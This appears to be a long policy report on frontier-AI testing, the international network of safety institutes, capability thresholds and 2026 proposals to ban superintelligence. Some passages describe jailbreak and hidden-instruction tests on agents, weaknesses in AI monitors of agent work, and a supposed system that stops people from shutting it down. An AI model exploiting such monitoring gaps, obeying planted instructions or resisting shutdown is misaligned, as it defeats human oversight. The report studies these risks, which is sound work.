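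The institute has since tightened its rules. Staff must justify giving a model internet access, and AISI is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a proper solution. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which made the test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker could look things up online or download tools. Tests run this way may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

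### How can governments allow for weak tests?

A safety margin lets a government or company act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI acted this way in August, when it strengthened its security because it could not rule out that its model had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the rating 25 days later. If it had waited, it would have continued some of its work on the model under weaker controls during that time.

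An institute could build a margin into its rules by treating a model as below a threshold only if its success rate on a dangerous task is probably under 10%. By the table of failed runs, the model would have to fail at least 29 times in a row to meet that standard. After only ten failures in a row, the institute would run more tests or treat the model as possibly dangerous.

A wide margin will sometimes impose costly protections on a harmless model. Anthropic's difficulties with its biology tests show that the uncertainty can last a long time, and companies will be reluctant to accept months of delay for a danger that may not exist. The margin is easier to justify for measures such as better security than for a halt, because those measures are useful even if the model turns out to be less capable than the testers feared.

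Repeated tests also help because models change. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few runs, that difference could be luck, since if both versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had solved it. A government that relied on the first result would have underestimated the model.

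Testers also have to keep producing harder tests. AISI expected the Zero Energy range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. The institute says it has repeatedly raised its forecasts of progress this year. If every new model solves a range, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, except by comparing speed and cost. AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which would at least allow a direct comparison.

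Governments can also use evidence from outside the tests. When a model finds an unknown flaw in software that people use, the result doesn't depend on how realistic a simulated network was. Developers can watch for misuse after release, and companies that suffer attacks can report them. But much of this evidence arrives only after someone has been harmed, and a public body may never see it unless the law requires companies to share it.

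GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates why such evidence matters. It was one of the two models that had broken into Hugging Face in July, but it never solved Zero Energy, and anyone who looked only at that result might have considered it fairly safe.

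## Can middle powers gain a joint say through the network of institutes?

Middle powers cannot yet make a joint decision about an AI model through the international network of safety institutes. The network's ten members have tested models together and agreed on some methods, but they have no common threshold and no shared right to obtain a model. The United States is a member, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two of the most advanced models.

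### From Seoul to San Diego

The network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which leaders signed in May 2024. It lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government said at the time that the agreement would bring together publicly backed institutes like its own, and countries would align their work on research, standards and testing.

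Six months later, the institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. All eleven Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy joined, as did Kenya, which had not signed. The membership has not changed since, and China is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Guidance was the closest to work on capability thresholds because it covered shared approaches to interpreting tests. Members that agreed on what a test result meant would be close to agreeing on when a model was too dangerous.

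In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, so that testing could keep up with the technology. Dropping the word "safety" may also have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, given what Vance had said in Paris, but the announcement did not mention this.

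US policy had already changed how the network worked. The American institute helped lead the first joint test in late 2024, but the lists of participants in the next two, both published after Trump took office, do not include it. The United States stayed in the network, though, and American methods still shape the network's work. NIST, the American standards agency, announced the network's list of agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network's first common guide, published in July 2026, also builds on a NIST document.

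More important for thresholds, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, which had been part of the network's original mission. The guide is for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments decide whether to adopt AI. This work is useful, but its focus has shifted somewhat away from the severe risks that ministers described at Seoul.

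### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. All were meant to improve methods, so none produced a verdict on whether a model was safe.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who ran the models? | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |
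| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed: one closed and one open for fraud and data leaks, two open for hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages | AI agents handling fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking puzzles |

In their first test, the institutes used easy, familiar benchmarks to see whether they would get the same results, and they did not. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore's first score for Llama on school mathematics was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States, which means Singapore counted nearly three times as many mistakes as the United States.

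The three teams compared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final number in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The gap was wider on reading comprehension, and no bug explained it. The British team got a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other teams kept theirs basic. Each score correctly measured how the model performed under that team's instructions.

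The second test looked at safeguards. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which dates it to February 10, 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

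Japan's own tests showed a much larger gap. One model followed 63.7% of a set of hostile instructions in Japanese and 26.3% in English. An institute that tested only in English would have greatly underestimated how easily the model could be manipulated in Japanese.

The institutes also checked whether an AI model could grade the answers in place of a person. The AI grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, the highest rate of any language. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people judged 81 unacceptable, and the AI grader caught only 41 of them.

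Human reviewers disagreed with one another too. When the models gave similar answers in French and English about disabling copyright protection, the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not. Canada's team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test of lawbreaking because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so up to a fifth may have come from the reviewers.

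The third test moved from chatbots to agents, which can use tools and take actions. In the part Singapore led, agents faced 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks the user openly asked for help with fraud, while in others the request was innocent but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal data. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one model handled an average of about 46% of the tasks safely and the other about 23%. These rates were well below those for chatbots in the second test, though the tasks and some of the models were different.

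AI graders did worse here as well, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the grader and the language. In one case the graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The institutes' results were also slightly inconsistent. The Canadian section of the report gives the first model's English score as 57.1% and the French section gives 60%, perhaps because the two teams counted ungradable tasks differently.

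The Canadian team found that the agents followed hidden instructions less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because their Farsi was too poor to carry them out. The team expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A good safety score can therefore come from a lack of ability, and a government that relied on it might wrongly assume that the next version would be just as safe.

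According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tasks. Doubling the models' token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That finding is already out of date, since newer models do benefit from much larger budgets. Faults in the test computers appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have been too low. The report also gives conflicting accounts of which model did worse when testers made its answers more random.

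Members also work in pairs. In Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak sensitive data while doing customer service and office work.

### Why do governments need comparable methods?

If the members had agreed in 2024 to restrict any model that scored at least 80 on the reading test, the American institute would have reported that Llama met the threshold, and the British and Singaporean institutes would have reported that it did not. Meta could then have cited two governments' results against the third's, even though all three institutes had done their work properly.

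The same thing could happen with a more dangerous ability. Suppose Canada and South Korea both repeat the hypothetical trial of laboratory novices, with the threshold set at twice as many successes with the model as without it. Canada recruits people with no training. Twelve of thirty succeed with the model and five without it, a ratio of 2.4. South Korea recruits biology students, of whom eighteen succeed with the model and twelve without it, a ratio of 1.5. The model crosses the threshold only in Canada, although it led to a similar number of extra successes in each trial, seven in Canada and six in South Korea.

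The network's guide addresses part of this problem by recommending that evaluators always score answers in the same way. It allows them to give models different instructions when measuring the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. The guide also recommends that evaluators record every setting and set aside 20% to 30% of the test questions until they have finished adjusting the prompts. Otherwise they may tune the model to the test.

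But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly question-and-answer tests. It leaves out detailed methods for agent tests such as Zero Energy, the British hacking test, and it excludes trials of how much a model helps people, such as the novice trial. The network therefore has no common method yet for the tests that would matter most for a severe-risk threshold. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

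They also disagree about some basic questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree evaluators should define their aims in advance, state how uncertain their results are and make their methods repeatable. The members had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Setting a threshold without one seems difficult.

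Secrecy is another obstacle. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold details of tests on weapons and hacking, so that nobody can misuse them and developers cannot train their models on the questions. This is sensible, but a government may hesitate to block a product because of a foreign test it cannot fully check.

France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out what decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. If the network's members answered those questions together for a dangerous capability, they would in effect be deciding which results should trigger action, and that could bring them closer to a threshold.

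Governments could agree to treat a model as dangerous if any one trusted member institute got it to complete an agreed task, without waiting for every institute to test in exactly the same way. A success proves much more than a failure, so one good demonstration should outweigh several institutes' failed attempts. Governments would still have to define the task and the conditions, and trust one another's work.

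### Testing models that others can withhold

The joint tests mostly used models that anyone can download, which made the tests easy to organize because nobody had to ask a company for permission. But new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in closed models, and members have very unequal access to those.

Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) explains that Britain's institute also had access and published its evaluation in April, while the EU received an offer only after talks. Most other governments had no access. Two members of the network could have held very different views of the danger because one had tested the model and the other had only read about it.

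The US government can also override the companies. In mid-June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. As worded, the order would have covered the foreign staff of every other institute in the network.

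The government relaxed the controls on June 30, about two and a half weeks later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so it had regained access by then.

The shutdown showed that a government with authority over a developer can stop a model within days, without an international method or a joint finding. But that government may not stop the models its allies fear. Canada has no formal say if the United States releases a model that Canada considers dangerous, or withholds one that Canada needs to find flaws in its hospitals' software.

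The executive order of June 2, under which developers may give American officials early access to new models, also strengthened Washington's position. Some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version that allowed more time for testing. The final order still allows 30 days, far more than the four days Britain's institute spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If companies give American officials the full 30 days, those officials will usually know more about a new model than anyone else in the network.

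The United States may also discuss thresholds with China instead of with its allies. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would reopen their official talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. A threshold that both accepted would cover nearly all the leading developers and would probably do more for safety than anything the network could agree on, but middle powers would have no vote on it. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels if the talks stall, though a host can only influence a negotiation, not decide its outcome.

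### Britain's offer to share its institute

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to open the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The government is separately seeking a wider agreement on AI through the G20.

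The offer could help countries that lack the money or staff to build their own version of Zero Energy. It might also make results more comparable, because several governments would use the same tests.

A British finding would still bind nobody. Before other governments could act on it, companies would have to let Britain share its results, and perhaps the models, with them. Each government would then need a law that attached a consequence to the finding and a regulator to apply it. In ordinary trade, countries sometimes agree to accept safety certificates from each other's laboratories. Those agreements work because both sides already have binding product standards, which most middle powers lack for frontier AI. Britain lacks them too, so other countries could give its institute's findings more legal force than Britain does.

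### A coalition led by Canada

Some policy advisers want a group of middle powers to create its own authority, separate from the United States and China. They discussed the idea at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, under rules that bar journalists from naming most of the speakers. One adviser said that if Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and argued that Canada needed a coalition to gain some bargaining power. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* also quotes an unnamed advocate who had recently visited California and said that people at the leading companies wanted middle powers to step in. That is encouraging if true, but the account is secondhand.

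It is less clear that Canada wants to lead. At Davos earlier that year, Carney had called for middle powers to work together, but one adviser in Ottawa saw little follow-up. At the G7 summit that same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

For a coalition's findings to bind developers, its members would have to agree on a threshold and a way of voting, and each would have to pass a law keeping models above the threshold off its market. They would also have to stay united if the United States threatened some of them with tariffs. A coalition that included the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Canada would be an important market, so companies would hesitate to ignore it. The members could still do little about a model that a company used only inside its own laboratories in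 California.

The EU may offer a shorter route, because its AI Office can already bring in outside experts to test a model. If the office appointed specialists from the Canadian, Japanese or Singaporean institutes, a joint finding could become evidence in a European case without a new treaty. But the Commission would make the decision, and any restriction would apply only in Europe. Canada would have more say than it does now, but much less than the joint authority the speakers in Ottawa wanted.

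### Preparing the institutes for a crisis

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests preparing institutions for a crisis that would make governments more willing to act. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding international rules are nearly impossible under present conditions. The United States has no reason to accept limits from abroad because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential model weights.

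A serious accident could change this. The Chernobyl disaster led to new international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments respond better when they can use existing institutions and expertise. Their proposal would make safety institutes public authorities with a formal role in a crisis, beyond advising and monitoring. Governments would draft treaties in advance, agree on red lines, and decide which conditions would trigger emergency powers. Developers would need a technical way to shut a model down.

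To make an institute's finding binding in such a crisis, a national parliament would have to give the institute emergency powers or require ministers to act on its warning. It would also have to specify the trigger conditions. Governments abandoned this same work on thresholds after Seoul, and they may find it no easier now. An order to shut down a model running on American computers would also need American cooperation, unless the developer had agreed beforehand to obey it.

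An obvious objection to a plan that depends on a crisis is that the first one might be too severe to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues propose preparing in advance, and their preparations would also be useful in a smaller emergency. Chatham House has since suggested that the network share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. It admits that the network is "not designed for political action", so the members would first have to give it a new mandate.

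### An agency with inspectors

The most ambitious proposal is an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's leaders suggested something similar for superintelligence in 2023. The agency's inspectors could visit data centers, check how much computation a developer was using, and test its models before and during internal use. A treaty would give them a right of access, which the present network lacks.

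However, the nuclear system is an awkward model for middle powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five nuclear powers it recognizes, including the United States and China, accept them voluntarily and only at some civilian sites. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could inspect Canada and Singapore thoroughly and still miss most frontier development.

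A useful agency would need the United States and China to accept inspections of their own developers, which Wilkinson and colleagues consider politically untenable at present. The treaty would also have to state what happens after a bad result. The IAEA cannot itself punish a country, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council in the same way, either country could block action against its own companies.

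Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of checking something physical. They can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. AI inspectors could similarly count chips. But to judge whether a model was dangerous, they would need common methods for agent tests and novice trials, which the network has not yet written.

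## What is the case for a ban, and how have governments answered it?

Campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence now, arguing that a trigger based on tests could come too late and that developers have too much influence over the tests. None of the six governments has accepted this. In September 2026, though, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission called for an international body that could bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. In November, Britain proposed a global agreement to keep AI under human control, but neither proposal would forbid companies to build anything.

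### The argument for prohibiting first

Andrea Miotti, who wrote the early criticism of company safety frameworks, now runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

The case for a ban starts from the possibility of permanent harm. A system far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion might stop anyone from switching it off, so its makers would have no chance to learn from the mistake. An if-then rule, which adds restrictions once tests find a dangerous capability, therefore helps only if the tests come before the harm.

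The time between a warning and a disaster could also be short if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that, at today's pace, a company would need twelve months to get from a worrying test result to superintelligence. A government could then take six months to check the result and order a halt, and still be in time. But if AI made research four times as fast, the company would need only three months, and the halt would come too late.

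Developers have a lot of control over the warning. They write the thresholds, decide when outsiders see a model, and may use it internally for months before then. Britain's institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, a week before its release.

Governments could fix some of this without a ban by setting thresholds well below the dangerous level and requiring earlier access for independent testers. But even an independent tester learns little when a model fails a dangerous task, and the case for a ban is strongest there. If nobody can show that a system is safe, and a mistake would be irreversible, it seems reasonable to make the developer wait.

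The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former politicians launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Its examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself without permission. Governments have not reached such an agreement, and the deadline is less than a month away.

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls for every country to license AI systems both before development and before release. Companies that can't meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market, and executives whose systems cause significant harm would face criminal liability. He also wants to halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better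 AI systems with little or no human help.

### What leverage would a coalition have?

In the earlier cost-benefit illustration, a ban became better than testing only once it removed 7.5% of the total risk, which a single middle power could hardly achieve. Campaigners therefore want middle powers to act together. Under a 2025 treaty proposal by Miotti and colleagues, middle powers would start the ban among themselves and use trade restrictions to pressure other countries.

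Their first source of leverage is access to their markets. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 30 of it from the coalition's members. If the members shut it out for ten years, it loses 300. But if it thinks that carrying on gives it a 5% chance of building a superintelligence worth 10,000, that chance is worth 500, so it will carry on.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The threat of losing a market works well when a government wants a small concession from a company, such as sharing a model with testers, but much less well when the company believes it would be giving up the most valuable invention in history. The threat would have more effect on a company that also took the danger seriously, since a 5% chance of an equally large disaster would cancel out the prize. The coalition's success may therefore depend more on persuading developers and their governments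 of the danger than on its share of the developers' sales.

The second source of leverage is the supply of chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory they need. Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools. Together, these countries could make it very hard for anyone to build new AI data centers.

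An embargo would not affect the chips that developers already have. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, after three years of a perfect embargo developers would have an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise have had, but no less than when it began. That might delay superintelligence considerably, but it would not prevent a company from reaching it with better algorithms on existing machines.

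The United States could also retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection. Leicht's warning against using the chip supply as leverage may be too strong for a limited delay of exports, but understandably, no government has tried.

### Can a law define superintelligence?

US legislators have run into this problem too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the sponsors themselves say AI already in use has the traits the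 bill would ban. If so, a court could apply the ban to products that millions of people use.

A vague definition is a serious flaw in a criminal law, but legislators could ban a process instead of a level of intelligence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. Legislators could ban that without specifying how intelligent the resulting system would have to be.

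Companies could get around such a rule cheaply. A developer might pay one employee to approve every change its AI proposes, and then say truthfully that a person was involved. The law would have to specify how much the person must understand and how long the review should take. This is difficult, but no harder than defining "meaningfully assist" in the Seoul text, and that difficulty did not lead governments to give up on thresholds.

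### Could anyone check compliance?

A ban is easiest to verify if superintelligence takes an enormous amount of computation, because large data centers are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are used for. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation.

Suppose superintelligence needs 10^27 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be about 3.7 × 10^25, within the range of existing models. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, and the ban would begin to cover ordinary products. Eventually inspectors would have to look at what a company was trying to build as well as how much computation it used.

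This weakens the case for a permanent ban that relies on counting chips. It matters less for a ban of a few years, which could give researchers time to develop better safety methods. It is also a problem for supporters of testing, because a company that can hide a forbidden training run can also hide a model from testers.

### What would a ban cost?

A narrow ban would spare today's products, and Aguirre says people could still build controllable AI that cures diseases and helps scientists. His opponents could reply that the same general models may lead to both this AI and the kind the ban targets, so the ban could hold back beneficial AI too.

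Even a perfectly narrow ban would do harm if it delayed a beneficial superintelligence. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

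That is a low bar for anyone who thinks the danger is real, and counting future generations would lower it further. But the bar rises as the delay gets longer. A fifty-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 3.7 percentage points to be justified. A delay is therefore much easier to justify than a ban with no realistic way of ending. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence includes conditions for ending the ban, but meeting them could take decades.

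### A ban without the United States and China

Campaigners can point out that governments have banned weapons without waiting for the great powers. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines began without the United States, China or Russia, and it still made the weapon much less acceptable.

The landmine treaty is a less encouraging example now that Finland, Estonia and Latvia have left it because they feared Russia. Governments may drop a ban when a rival that never joined starts to look dangerous, and many expect superintelligence to matter far more in a war than landmines do.

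Aguirre reports that, at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A coalition could still ban superintelligence on its own territory, slow the supply of chips and prepare a treaty for a future American government to sign. These steps would help somewhat, but most of the danger would remain until the United States and China agreed.

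### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought the Artificial Superintelligence Bill to the British Parliament on September 8, 2026. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", according to Stan.

The bill's ban on "development" would cover work inside a laboratory before anything is on sale, which the European Commission's power to withdraw models from the market does not clearly cover. Its ban on "operation" would cover a system built abroad and run in Britain. Because the bill prohibits superintelligence by default, the government could act without a bad test result. But it would need a way to tell whether a system was a superintelligence, and testing would be the obvious one.

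Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support the bill. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers, Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and politicians as far apart as John McDonnell on the Labour left and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The group is unusually varied, but it makes up only about one in twenty members of the two houses.

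Their letter, which ControlAI published, also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and build a "coalition of the willing". This was their answer to the complaint that a British ban alone would achieve little. Sobel told the Guardian he wanted a clear framework in which nobody could create superintelligent AI.

The government refused to support the bill, which made it very unlikely to pass. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. Such bills come up on only a few Fridays a year, behind other bills, and a single MP can usually block one by shouting "object". The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on November 13. There is no sign that the bill advanced that day, and Britain had no ban in early December.

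Burnham did take up the letter's other request by seeking an international agreement through the G20. The agreement would cover human control, and he has not proposed a ban.

### The institute's warning about self-improving AI

The campaigners' strongest new evidence came from the government's own testers. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports on a November 29 letter to Burnham about self-improving AI from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute. They told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

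The most detailed account of the letter's figures is in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post whose author is openly alarmed by them:

- OpenAI says that each of its researchers directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. At the start of the year it was half a day.
- Anthropic says that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.
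- METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before because of this.
- About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them.

Reading one flagged record in two thousand is a weak check. If 100 of the flagged records showed serious misconduct and staff chose which ones to read at random, they would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of those 100. Anthropic's staff presumably read the most worrying records first, but then they rely on an AI monitor to rank them.

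AI monitors also make mistakes. When testers asked GPT-6.2 Astra to look for known violations by another model, it missed 19% of them. When it could also read that model's written reasoning, it missed 51%, ai-monitor reports. The reasoning may have made the other model's behavior look innocent.

All this supports the claim that governments might get little warning, but it does not show that superintelligence is close. The AI Security Institute notes in its primer that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and develop safeguards. If AI research is now twice as fast, a test that takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, is as out of date when it is finished as one that took ten months used to be.

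As far as published accounts show, the letter did not lead the institute to support a ban. Such an uncertain warning can justify either a ban or more testing. A campaigner would say the government should not let companies go further until safety methods improve, while a minister could say the institute needs more money for tests. Burnham's government had just put another £500 million into testing, AI-based cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

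### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

Burnham published the letter on November 30 and gave the parliamentary Liaison Committee his four principles, which the government calls guardrails. He hopes the G20 countries will adopt them in 2027 as a "Manchester Compact". He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

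His language was close to the campaigners'. He called self-improving AI a "dangerous tipping point" and said nations must "draw a line in the sand". The line, he said, is that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

A red line is a rule that treats some use, behavior or capability of AI as unacceptable in all circumstances. Burnham's principle allows no exceptions, since it uses the word "always", but it describes an outcome that everyone wants without specifying what a developer must not do. A company could let AI design almost all of its next model and still say that humans were in control. To make the principle a usable red line, the G20 would have to forbid something specific, such as training a new model when no qualified person has reviewed the changes that AI made to it.

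The compact doesn't set an evaluation result that would trigger intervention either. Its third guardrail would let independent experts check how developers manage the risks, which could provide the measurements for such a trigger. Under the first, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", but Burnham did not say what result would count as going wrong, who would step in, or whether they could stop a training run.

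So far the compact is neither a red line nor a trigger. It could become a trigger if the international standards the institute is preparing include a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. The G20 would struggle to agree on either, since its members include China and the United States, whose president had rejected any international scheme two months earlier.

### What other leaders said in 2026

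Leaders at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 talked about AI far more urgently than they had at the Paris summit in 2025. A UN scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the attack on Hugging Face. Aguirre reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI and that Macron was among the leaders who pressed for stronger controls.

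The most important text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), came from Norway and Finland on September 21. In it, leaders and ministers asked for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

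The proposal brought back capability thresholds, which had dropped out of the main summit texts after Seoul. The signatories were in effect proposing that states meet when a model crosses a threshold, but they did not say where the thresholds should lie. If the institution had existed in September and had adopted OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered a meeting, and the states would have had only two days to hold it before the model's release.

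A meeting is still better than nothing. It could give Canada or Singapore the details of a dangerous model before they appear in the news. Governments could also use it to agree on sanctions or a pause, though they could just as easily fail to agree.

Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, France, the United States, China, Japan and India did not sign at first.

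On November 9, Macron hosted his own meeting, where leaders and companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories included six countries (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

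| Government | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Not among the first signatories | Signed |
| European Union | Signed by the president of the Commission | Not listed |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Not listed | Not listed |
| Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| France | Not among the first signatories | Signed as host |

The September call stayed open to new signatures, and the Paris Call was also open to them when Canada first published it. Leaders do not call for a ban on superintelligence or for slower development in either text.

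OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were among the companies that signed in Paris. Those developing frontier models promised to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They did not say when they would use these mechanisms, whereas companies at Seoul had promised to stop if the risk was too high.

The text goes further than the British guardrails in some ways. Signatories agreed to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, from development onwards. Policymakers promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The developers acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, but made no specific promise to address it. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification as an urgent priority, while Canada's copy leaves the word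 out, perhaps because it used an earlier draft.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it contains no shared limits on risk, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions.

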